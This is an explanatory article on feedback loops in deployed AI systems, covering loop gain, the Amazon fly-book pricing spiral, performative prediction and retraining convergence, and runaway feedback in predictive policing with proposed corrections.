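# Feedback loops in deployed AI systems and how they escalate beyond their intended context

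## What a feedback loop in a deployed AI system is

A feedback loop forms when a system's output changes its surroundings in a way that changes its later input. Engineers built feedback loops long before they had a theory of them. A float valve kept water at a constant level in Alexandria in the third century BC, and James Watt designed a speed governor for his steam engines in 1788, but James Clerk Maxwell didn't publish his mathematical treatment of governors until 1868. An AI system can become part of a feedback loop once people or other software act on its outputs. A recommender changes what people read, a credit model changes who gets a loan, and each later takes in data shaped by those changes. Many of these loops are useful, but some enlarge a small error on every pass until it affects people or systems that the AI was never meant to affect.

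### Once round the loop

A news site, for example, might use a model to choose articles. The model scores the available articles for one reader, and the site shows that reader the top one. The reader, who is the environment here, opens or ignores it and may come away with a slightly different interest in the subject. The site observes whether the reader clicked and updates the reader's profile, which is the starting point for the next round.

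Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write this cycle as a pair of equations for generative models, the kind that produce text, images or actions:

a(n) = Φ(c(n))  and  c(n+1) = ψ(c(n), a(n))

c(n) is the model's context at round n, meaning everything in its input so far. Φ turns that context into an action a(n), and ψ determines how the world responds and how that response is added to the context. Developers design and test Φ, but they don't design ψ, which Amo Alonso and Pavone describe as unknown, only partly observed and outside the model's control. The loop's behaviour depends on both Φ and ψ, so testing the model alone can't establish how the loop will behave.

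Something has to carry the effect of one round into the next. That carrier is the loop state, and it can sit in quite different places:

- Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training: a lender retrains its scoring model on the loans that the model approved.
- A stored record: a missed payment lowers a borrower's credit score, and the model reads the score at the next application.
- A conversation: a chatbot's wrong guess about a user's job stays in the transcript and colours the later replies.
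- An agent's files (an agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results): the agent saves a mistaken note and reads it back the next morning.
- A person's beliefs: a reader's opinion shifts with the articles on offer, and the reader's clicks shift with it.
- A market price: estimates of house prices influence what people pay, and the sale prices feed later estimates, an example from Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*.

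These states change at very different speeds. A conversation changes with every message, while the weights change only when someone retrains the model. Amo Alonso and Pavone rank retraining as the slowest loop. A model whose weights never change can still be part of a feedback loop, since only the first item on the list involves retraining.

### Loop gain and delay

Loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small deviation. A loop that enlarges a deviation each time round is a reinforcing loop, and a loop that shrinks it is a damping loop. Let x(t) be the size of some effect after round t, g the loop gain, and d a steady push that enters from outside on every round:

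x(t+1) = g·x(t) + d

If the effect settles, it settles at a level x* that another round leaves unchanged, so x* = g·x* + d, which gives x* = d/(1−g). Subtracting x* = g·x* + d from x(t+1) = g·x(t) + d gives e(t+1) = g·e(t), where e(t) = x(t) − x* is the distance from that level. After t rounds, the distance is therefore the starting distance times g^t. When g is between 0 and 1, the distance shrinks towards zero and x settles at d/(1−g). When g is above 1, the distance grows without limit, and so does x. When g is exactly 1, there is no resting level, and x grows by d every round.

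With d = 10 and a starting value of zero, a gain of 0.5 produces 10, 15, 17.5 and so on towards 20. A gain of 1.2 produces 10, 22, 36.4 and so on, passing 1,800 on the twentieth round. A loop that settles can still reach a large value. With the same d, a gain of 0.9 settles at 100 and a gain of 0.99 at 1,000, so a loop can shrink every deviation from its resting level and still magnify a steady bias a hundredfold.

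Engineers call reinforcing loops positive feedback and damping loops negative feedback, but usage varies. Some writers go by the sign of the returned signal, so they would call a loop with a gain of 0.9 positive even though it damps. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that others use "negative" for any loop with bad results. They prefer to ask whether the whole system converges, and whether it converges to a state anyone wants. That seems right for AI systems, where the gain rarely stays constant. Growth usually reaches a limit, such as when buyers run out of money or a reader's interest reaches its maximum, and this can make a reinforcing loop settle. In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender pushed its users' interest in an item towards the extremes, where it stayed, so the result was both stable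 and polarised.

Delay can turn a damping loop into a harmful one. Suppose an operator removes a share k of the deviation each round, so that x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t). With k = 1, the deviation is gone after one round. Now suppose the operator's reading is one round old, so that the correction is k·x(t−1). With k = 1, a new deviation of 1 now produces the sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, and the swing repeats forever because each correction is based on the previous round's deviation. The swings die away at k = 0.5 but grow at k = 1.5, although a correction of that strength would settle if the reading were current.

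Delay in a reinforcing loop slows the growth per day and also postpones when anyone can see it. Donella Meadows ranked twelve places to intervene in a complex system by effectiveness. She put the length of delays near the bottom and the gain of reinforcing loops somewhat higher.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs produced an unusually clear example of a feedback loop. Michael Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a researcher in his Berkeley laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

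The next day both prices had gone up, and Eisen began to track them. Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The loop gain, which is the product of these two factors, was about 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by roughly 27%. Ten rounds multiply a price by almost eleven, enough to raise bordeebook's price from about $2.2 million on the day of the discovery to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

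These simple rules required no learning, and the loop's only state was the pair of listed prices. Commercial software made such rules easy to set. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could, for instance, keep a price always $1 below a rival's. Each rule made some sense alone. Profnath presumably wanted to undercut the competition slightly. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in. The problem was the product of the two factors, which neither seller could work out from its own settings.

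In the notation above, d was zero because neither rule used anything from outside the loop, such as a cost or the price of a used copy. The gain was above 1, so the prices could only rise; they would have fallen towards zero if it had been below 1. Eisen remarks that the programs lacked a built-in sanity check. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. That was still 1.27059 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was still running. If profnath had gone back to its old rule, the price would have returned to its peak after about 51 daily rounds.

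A sanity check is a form of feedback, since it compares an output with a limit and corrects it. Useful systems depend on loops like this. A coding agent, for example, would be much less useful if it couldn't read its own test results. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) describes a standard design in which one part of a program monitors another, analyses what it finds, plans a change and carries it out. Companies do something similar by hand when they collect users' ratings and complaints, which *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) treats as part of how providers monitor and refine their products. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that reliable behaviour requires feedback while the model runs, because no training procedure can list in advance every situation the model will meet.

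### Errors, outside changes and attacks

Many failures in AI systems involve no feedback loop. A one-off error, for example, is a wrong output that doesn't affect later inputs. If a clerk had typed a few extra digits into the price of the fly book, the listing would have looked just as absurd on Eisen's first visit, but the price would have been the same on his second. The overnight rise and the constant ratio between the two prices revealed the loop.

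Changes in the outside world are harder to separate from a loop, because they produce trends too. In the hospital examples in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), an ageing population changes the mix of patients whatever software the hospital runs, whereas a model that sorts patients by urgency may alter who arrives and when. The test is whether the change would have happened with the system switched off. The system's own logs are often not enough to tell, because the data drifts in either case. Regular retraining doesn't prove a loop either. If new records reach the training set regardless of what the model decided, Pagan and colleagues count the system as having memory but no loop through its training data.

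A feedback loop can arise from ordinary operation, without anyone intending to manipulate the system as an attacker does. The damage can look much the same. An attacker who plants false training records leaves a model with a distorted sample, and so does a lender that never sees how its rejected applicants would have repaid.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, from the EU's AI Act, covers attacks and feedback loops in separate paragraphs. It describes the loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" and requires action only for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. That would exclude the booksellers' programs and an agent with fixed weights that acts on its own mistaken notes. The requirement isn't in force yet. The rules for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial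 Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator.

### Which part of a decision the loop changes

Pagan and colleagues classify loops by following a single automated decision about a person. The person comes forward, has certain real characteristics, and leaves measurable traces of them. A model predicts an outcome from those traces, a person or system uses the prediction to make a decision, and the real outcome appears later. If the decision affects none of the earlier steps, the system is an open loop. If it changes one of them, the loop is named after that step.

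| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward next time | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's opinion |
| Feature | The measurements of the person | A loan, once repaid, raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | The data that train or test the model | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans |
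| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

The last row is a clear example of performative prediction, in which predictions change the distribution of the outcomes they predict, but any of the five loops can produce it.

Pagan and colleagues call it an adversarial loop when people deliberately respond to a decision rule. A student who learns that a college weighs test scores might study the subject, which changes a real characteristic, or drill for the test, which changes only the measurement. The difference matters to the college, but its model receives the same higher score in both cases. Several loops can also run at once. Lending can involve all five, and a remedy for one may leave the others unchanged.

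The simulation by Pagan and colleagues also shows that a feedback loop can either increase or reduce bias. They modelled a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling version, users who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. One group shrank from 504 members to 89. In the feature version, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, but the loop removed the error because each recommendation produced a new, accurate measurement. These results depend on the researchers' chosen assumptions, so they show what each loop can do but not how often it happens in practice.

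Pagan and colleagues built the scheme from dynamical systems theory and then checked it against 24 papers, many of them about fairness in decisions about people. The scheme fits those decisions best, and has no obvious place for an agent's saved files or prices set by a rival program.

### Intended context and escalation

The intended context of a system is the task, users, resources, permissions and time span for which someone approved it. The AI Act has a similar term, "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as the use a system's provider specifies, including the context and conditions of use. The same article counts some uses outside that purpose as reasonably foreseeable misuse, including those that result from interaction with other AI systems. Intended context is slightly wider because it also includes what an operator allowed in a particular deployment,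 such as how much money an agent may spend or which accounts it may open.

A loop escalates when its effects grow in size, duration or reach until they leave the intended context. Growth in size means the quantity itself exceeds what anyone approved, as the price of the fly book did. Growth in duration means the loop keeps running after its task or allotted time is over. For example, an agent might retry a failed job all night at its owner's expense. Growth in reach means the effects spread to people, systems or tasks that the approval didn't cover, such as when one company's house-price estimates move the prices that another company's model uses as data. The booksellers' loop escalated enormously in size but had hardly any reach, as used copies on the same page still started at $35.54.

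A loop gain above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for escalation. An operator may halt a reinforcing loop while its effects are still within bounds, and a damping loop can settle far outside them. How far a loop's effects spread depends less on gain than on what the system connects to. Kolt and colleagues argue that closer connections between AI and other systems make it easier for a failure in one to spread to the rest, and that a small defect in a foundation model (a general model on which many products are built) can appear in all of those products. They think AI systems in closed or sparsely connected settings probably pose less severe risks.

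## When repeated retraining settles and when it runs away

Many companies deal with changing data by repeatedly fitting a new model to recent records and deploying it. If the deployed model helped to shape those records, each new model depends partly on the one before. The sequence may approach a model that further retraining does not change, or it may swing back and forth or grow without limit. The outcome depends on how much the data change in response to the deployed model, and how sensitive the fitting procedure is to those changes.

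### A model and the data it produces

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), illustrates the argument by plotting the outcome against the forecast on a square, with both between 0 and 1. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. The argument proves that such a forecast exists, but not that repeatedly correcting a forecast will lead to it.

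Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, took up that second problem for machine learning. One of their examples is the loop in which a bank's high interest rates make default more likely. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of records that appears once the bank deploys θ. Each record z contains a person's features and the outcome. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one record. Retraining is then

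θ(t+1) = G(θ(t))

where G(θ) is the model with the smallest average loss on D(θ). A stable point is a model θ* with G(θ*) = θ*, so retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. In this basic version the world has no memory, and deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times.

### The convergence theorem

Three numbers decide whether the theorem applies.

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes: W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε·‖θ − θ′‖. W is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
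- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss: ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)·‖θ − θ′‖². With γ above zero, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.
- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. If θ or z moves by some distance, the gradient ∇ℓ changes by at most β times that distance.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting model. The remaining distance shrinks geometrically:

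‖θ(t) − θ*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t · ‖θ(0) − θ*‖

To see why, take two deployed models, θ and θ′. Their data differ by at most ε·‖θ − θ′‖. At G(θ′), the best fit to the second data set, the average gradient on that data set is zero. Switching to the first data set changes the gradient there by at most β times the distance between the data sets, which is at most βε·‖θ − θ′‖. Strong convexity makes the gradient at distance r from the lowest point at least γr, so γ·‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ βε·‖θ − θ′‖. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is an upper bound on the loop gain of retraining. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it converges to a unique stable point.

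Convergence can fail if any one of the assumptions does not hold. Suppose the loss is βyθ, which has no curvature, with θ between −1 and 1 and every outcome y equal to εθ. A positive θ makes the outcomes positive, and the best fit to positive outcomes is θ = −1. That makes the outcomes negative, and the best fit is now θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. An abrupt response can also remove the stable point. If the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining under squared loss alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0, and no forecast matches the outcome it produces.

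A loop that doesn't meet the condition may still settle, though, because the condition covers the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 real credit records. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. They also tried taking a single gradient step per round instead of fitting a new model. This also settled for small ε, although none of the values they tried met the theoretical condition for that variant.

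### A forecast that raises its own target

Suppose the average outcome is 10 + ε × forecast, and each retraining sets the forecast to the latest average. That average is the best fit under squared loss, for which β = γ, so the theorem's threshold is ε = 1. The forecasts follow

θ(t+1) = 10 + ε·θ(t)

which is the equation for loop gain from the previous section, with ε as the gain. Starting from 0, the forecasts run through the same numbers as before: 10, 15, 17.5 and on towards 20 with ε = 0.5, and 10, 22, 36.4 and upwards with ε = 1.2. With ε = 0.5 they miss the average they produce by 10, 5 and 2.5, but with ε = 1.2 the misses are 10, 12 and 14.4. An analyst who retrains to correct the last error makes the next one larger.

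Even at ε = 1.2, the equation θ = 10 + 1.2θ has a solution, θ = −50. Retraining would leave a forecast of exactly −50 unchanged, but each round would increase any other forecast's distance from −50 by a fifth. So retraining may never reach a stable point even when one exists.

The sensitivity ε does not capture the direction of the response. Traffic forecasts tend to make themselves wrong, because drivers crowd onto the road a service recommends. If the average outcome is 10 − 1.2 × forecast, repeated retraining from a forecast of 0 gives forecasts of 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.88, and the swings keep widening.

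### Stable models that are neither best nor harmless

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, but another model might have an even lower loss on its own data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it produces. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin that comes up heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where X is a visible feature equal to 1 or −1. The model forecasts this probability as 1/2 + θX. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1−ε), whereas the optimal model has θ = μ/(1−2ε).

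With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25. When X is 1, it forecasts heads with probability 75%, heads comes up 75% of the time, and the average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It forecasts 83% when the true probability is 77%, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to achieve a low loss. Learning fits the data as they are, while steering moves the data to where prediction is easier. A platform that looks only at its prediction error can't tell which one reduced it.

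A stable model can still cause harm. Suppose a bank sets interest rates for a group based on its forecast of the group's default rate. If the forecast were zero, 10% would default, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the default rate by half a point. This is the example above with ε = 0.5, so retraining settles at a forecast of 20%, and 20% default. The forecast is exactly right, but half of the defaults happen only because of it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it. To discover the harm, the bank would need to know what happens under a different forecast, which its current records don't show.

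The theory does limit the gap between stable and optimal models to 2Lε/γ, if the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data. This limit is tight when the feedback is weak, but too loose to be of much use when it is strong. It also covers only prediction error, so it guarantees nothing about defaults.

### When the population remembers earlier models

How people respond to a new model depends partly on what came before it. Borrowers start from the finances they already have, and some learn late that a lending rule has changed. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) therefore let the next distribution depend on both the previous distribution and the model: D(t) = Tr(D(t−1); θ(t)). The aim is now to reach a stable pair, a model and a distribution that leave each other unchanged. If ε bounds how strongly Tr responds to both arguments, retraining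 converges when ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. This is stricter than the earlier condition, and under squared loss it lowers the limit on ε from 1 to one half.

One of their examples shows that the stricter condition is necessary. Scaled to the forecasts above, the example has an average outcome of 10 + ε × previous average + ε × forecast. Retraining sets the forecast equal to the previous average, so the two effects add up to a gain of 2ε. With ε = 0.6, which satisfies the memoryless theorem's condition, the forecasts again run 10, 22, 36.4 and keep rising.

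A short trial would miss the danger here, because raising the forecast by 1 raises the average by only 0.6 in the first round. If the bank then holds the forecast fixed, the average keeps climbing until it settles 1.5 higher. Waiting for the population to settle before each retraining wouldn't stabilize this loop, because its gain would then be 1.5 instead of 1.2.

Brown and colleagues adapted the credit simulation to three groups of borrowers. One group responded to the current model, one to the previous model, and one to the model before that. A lender that retrained every third round needed fewer retrainings to converge when the response was weak or moderate, but a lender that retrained every round converged sooner. Because the fastest group responded earlier, at a moderate response strength it received 2.37% more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the slowest group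 when the lender retrained every round, and 2.09% more when the lender retrained every third round.

### Errors that vanish and errors that spread

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, follow the model's errors instead of its parameters. Their loops are hidden in the sense that nobody intended them, as with the house-price estimates mentioned earlier. Let f(t) be the distribution of the prediction errors at step t. One pass through sampling, training, prediction and use turns it into f(t+1). The main theorem supposes that some fixed shape g, squeezed by a factor ψ(t), always lies above the error distribution. For a single outcome variable, this means

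f(t)(x) ≤ ψ(t)·|g(ψ(t)·x)|

If ψ(t) grows without limit, all the errors shrink towards zero, which Veprikov and colleagues call a positive feedback loop. If ψ(t) falls to zero, the errors spread out without limit, which they call error amplification.

They checked both limits with linear regression models on two synthetic data sets of 2,000 items each. At each step they added a new item to the data. With probability p, its value was scattered around the model's own prediction, and otherwise it was the true value. A second setting, s, scaled the scatter relative to the model's recent error. With p = 1 and s = 0, so that everyone followed the predictions exactly, the errors shrank towards zero. With p = 1 and s = 3, the errors spread out. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, their distribution hardly changed, so a real system need not approach either extreme.

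The falling error in a collapse can be misleading, because by the end of the run the model's own predictions have replaced the true values in the data. An error of zero then means only that the model's predictions match its earlier ones. The theorem also has a practical weakness, because it classifies systems by the behaviour of ψ(t), which an operator can't determine from the design beforehand and would have to estimate from the errors as they accumulate.

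### Which signals survive strong feedback

The convergence theorem is silent about loops with strong feedback, which may include many recommenders. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still settle there if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. For each item, let the average outcome be s + b × prediction. The stable signal s might be the quality of a video, and b is the strength of the feedback. Retraining minimises the squared error plus a penalty δ × prediction², a common form of regularisation, which discourages large predictions. The best fit is then

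p(t+1) = (s + b·p(t)) / (1 + δ)

The penalty divides the loop gain by 1 + δ, so retraining converges whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and it settles at s/(1 + δ − b). A large enough δ therefore makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is. In the runaway example, where s = 10 and b = 1.2, a penalty of δ = 1 changes the forecasts to 5, 8, 9.8 and so on, approaching 12.5.

The settled forecasts are inaccurate. At a forecast of 12.5, the average outcome is 10 + 1.2 × 12.5 = 25, twice the forecast. The items keep their order, however, since an item with s = 20 settles at a forecast of 25 and stays ahead. If only the ranking matters, an operator can instead rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the predictions then turn towards the stable signal under any amount of positive feedback, unless they start out exactly opposed to it.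 In his example, clicks depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, and repeated retraining eventually ranks by quality. With those weights, the guaranteed rate is slow, taking about 22 rounds to cut the misalignment (measured by the tangent of half the angle between predictions and signal) to a tenth.

The ranking result depends on every item having the same feedback strength. Hardt also covers the case where b varies between items and each item settles at its own s/(1 + δ − b). If δ = 1, an item with s = 10 and b = 1.2 settles at 12.5, while a better item with s = 12 and b = 0.5 settles at 8. The worse item ranks higher because its audience responds more to promotion. A stable signal can also be undesirable. If viewers would click on alarming headlines under any ranking, retraining will preserve that preference.

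The same equation can be used to measure the feedback. While s and b stay constant, each change in the prediction is b/(1 + δ) times the previous change, so two successive retrainings are enough to calculate b. In the unpenalised example, the forecast rises by 10 and then by 12, which gives b = 1.2. Hardt points out that the calculation stops working once the signal or the feedback drifts.

### What remains for large neural networks

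Strong convexity fails for neural networks. Their loss can have many local minima, so there may be no single best fit, and training may not find it if there is one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to drop this assumption. Li and Wai proved that a gradient method can still reach a point where the average gradient, measured on the data the model itself produces, is close to zero, so further small training steps would hardly change the model. This result is weaker than the original theorem because such a point needn't be unique, and a quite different model might fit the same data better.

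Mofakhami and colleagues measure the difference between two models by their outputs instead of their weights, an approach that Kehrenberg and colleagues consider a better match for neural networks. Two networks with different weights can behave identically, and the people affected see only the behaviour. The loss then has to be convex in the outputs, as ordinary losses such as squared error are. With suitable versions of the other assumptions, retraining again converges. The result still depends on each retraining finding the best available fit, which nobody can generally verify for a large network.

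The guarantees are also weaker with limited data. When a lender sees only a sample from D(θ), Perdomo and colleagues require ε < γ/(2β). The sample size that suffices grows like (1/(εr))^m, where r is the desired closeness to the stable point and m is the number of values in each record. With εr = 0.1 and ten values, this is on the order of ten billion records. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the formula gives no useful bound for images or text.

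The theory also assumes that the population finishes reacting before the next retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the reaction might take hours for road traffic and years for borrowers. They think repeated retraining is a practical way to search for a stable point only where samples are easy to obtain, as in a simulation.

The prospects for stability are better if a prediction changes only the outcome of the person it concerns and doesn't change anyone's features. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a school that offers extra help to pupils with a low predicted chance of graduating. Perdomo has shown how to find a stable model in such cases without assuming smoothness or a limit on sensitivity. The school example fits only if the school has enough staff, since otherwise helping one pupil takes help away from another.

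Even with a simple model, an operator rarely knows ε. Measuring it directly would mean deploying many different models and recording how the population reacts to each, which is expensive and sometimes unethical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set made this way, and most experiments add an invented response to real records, as the credit simulations do. Brown and colleagues therefore advise reading their guarantees as conditional: if the world's response isn't too sensitive to the model or to past data, simple retraining is a sensible policy. It is easier to check whether a deployed model is already stable, even for a neural network. The operator collects fresh data under the current model, trains a second model on them and sees whether it does clearly better on those data. If it doesn't, retraining would change little, although the bank with the 20% default rate would also pass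 this check.

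## When a system's decisions choose the data it learns from

The theory of retraining assumes that an operator can collect fresh records on everyone the model affects, but many operators can't. A lender never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Police discover drug offences only where they patrol, and a video site measures watch time only for the videos it displays. In selective observation like this, outcomes are recorded only where the system acted, so its earlier choices shape what is later treated as evidence about the world.

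Selective observation distorts raw counts, because they depend on both how often something happens and how often anyone looks. If two districts have the same crime rate but one receives 90% of the patrols, about 90% of the incidents officers discover will come from that district. Dividing by the number of patrols removes the distortion, but it can't produce a rate for a district that nobody patrols. Acting on a prediction may also change the outcome. When a hospital treats a patient because of a high risk score, the record shows what happened with the treatment but not what would have happened without it.

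### Two districts and an urn

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur from records of past incidents, and police forces use the forecasts to direct patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce this to one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for past incidents in district A and black balls for past incidents in district B. Each day has three steps:

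1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour.
2. The officer discovers an incident there with probability λ_A in district A or λ_B in district B. These are the true crime rates.
3. If the officer discovers an incident, the force adds one ball of that district's colour to the urn.

The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the probability that the officer goes to A the next day. The model contains no prejudice, since the officer detects crime at its true rate in both districts. Ensign and colleagues count a policy as correct if each district's share of patrols matches its share of crime.

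Suppose first that the two rates are equal, so the correct split is half and half. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a random value rather than at half. That value is drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with many balls, the share stays close to its starting value. With 609 red and 379 black balls, for example, the share of red stays close to 62%, typically within three percentage points, even though crime is equally common in both districts.

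Now let the rates differ slightly, at 10% in A and 11% in B, so that A should receive 47.6% of patrols. With n_A red and n_B black balls in the urn, the probability that the next ball added is red is

n_A·λ_A / (n_A·λ_A + n_B·λ_B)

When the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, this equals 47.6%, which is the right answer. But the new balls change the next day's draw. Once 40% of the balls are red, the next new ball is red with probability 37.7%, and at 20% red the probability is 18.5%. The probability is always a little below red's current share, so that share keeps shrinking. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the officer ends up going only to B.

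The proof doesn't establish how fast the drift happens, and with these rates it is extremely slow. If each colour's count is divided by its starting count, black grows roughly as the 1.1th power of red. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, black typically takes about 2.9 million daily visits, or nearly 8,000 years, to outnumber red two to one. A bigger gap in crime rates speeds up the drift, and so does a shorter memory, because recent incidents then make up more of the urn.

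Ensign and colleagues included both in their experiments, which reuse data from a 2016 simulation of drug policing in Oakland by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day. The two districts with the most police records started with 609 and 379 balls, and their drug use, estimated from health survey data, was 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Over 1,000 days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the first district, though that district's correct share was 56.7%. Police records could differ widely from the drug use estimates even at the start. A third district had only 7 recorded incidents, compared with 609 in the first, but its estimated drug use was 64% as high.

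### Discarding incidents to correct the count

The correction adds a second draw to the urn model. After discovering an incident, the officer draws another ball, and the force adds a new ball only if the two colours differ. If p is the share of red balls, the force now adds a red ball with probability p·λ_A·(1 − p) and a black ball with probability (1 − p)·λ_B·p. Both probabilities contain the factor p(1 − p), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the urn contains, and the shares settle at 47.6% red and 52.4% black.

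In practice, the force discards an incident more often the more it patrols the place where the incident occurred. Here is the expected result for 100 days on which the officer mostly went to A:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 90 | 10 |
| True rate per visit | 10% | 11% |
| Incidents discovered | 9 | 1.1 |
| Share of incidents kept | 10% | 90% |
| Incidents kept | 0.9 | 0.99 |

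In the raw record, A appears to have about eight times as much crime as B. Filtering restores the true ratio of 10 to 11. A police force could also keep every incident and divide each area's count by the probability of a visit there, which gives 9/0.9 = 10 for A and 1.1/0.1 = 11 for B. Survey statisticians have used this weighting, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952. The estimate for B is less reliable, though, because it rests on about one incident. If the officer never goes to B, there are no incidents to reweight, which is why some systems reserve a few decisions for random exploration.

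Real police records also contain reports from residents, which arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Let w_d be the weight on discovered incidents and w_r the weight on reported ones, with w_d + w_r = 1. If residents report crime at its true rate, the long-run share x of patrols in A satisfies

x / (1 − x) = λ_A·(w_d·x + w_r) / (λ_B·(w_d·(1 − x) + w_r))

With reports alone (w_d = 0), x takes its correct value. With discoveries alone, the equation has no solution between 0 and 1 unless the rates are equal, so the patrols end up concentrated in one district. With equal weights, x for the two busiest Oakland districts settles at about 60%, compared with the correct 56.7%. At least in this model, adding reports therefore reduces the runaway feedback to a moderate exaggeration. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove the error, and that it is largest where crime rates differ,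 which is also where a forecast would be most useful.

The same filter works on a more realistic forecaster. PredPol, once a leading commercial product, treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. Its forecast for a place r at time t is

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − t_i))

where μ_r is a constant background rate and the sum runs over past recorded incidents at times t_i. Each incident raises the forecast at once, and the increase fades at rate ω. Over time it adds up to θ further expected incidents. The formula makes no distinction between a burglary that a resident reported and an offence that an officer came across because of yesterday's forecast.

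Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of patrols with an implementation of this algorithm, refitting it each day to the previous 180 days of incidents. Over 300 runs, the allocation swung widely and didn't settle at the correct shares. When they filtered the discovered incidents before passing them to the program, the allocation fluctuated around the correct shares, though still with a lot of noise. A police force could apply this filter without access to the software's internals, but it would have to know how likely each patrol was, and its officers would have to notice crime equally well everywhere.

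Residents' reports can be biased too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, who used only crimes that victims reported. The forecasts still contained too few hotspots in districts where victims rarely went to the police. This was a one-off distortion rather than a feedback loop, since patrols had no effect on the data, but filtering discovered incidents would not correct it.

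### Evidence from actual police forces

The urn result is a theorem about a model, and the Oakland results are simulations. The best real experiment took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. Which one was used each day was random, and the officers didn't know. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of those arrested between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but more crimes also occurred there, so arrests per crime were no higher.

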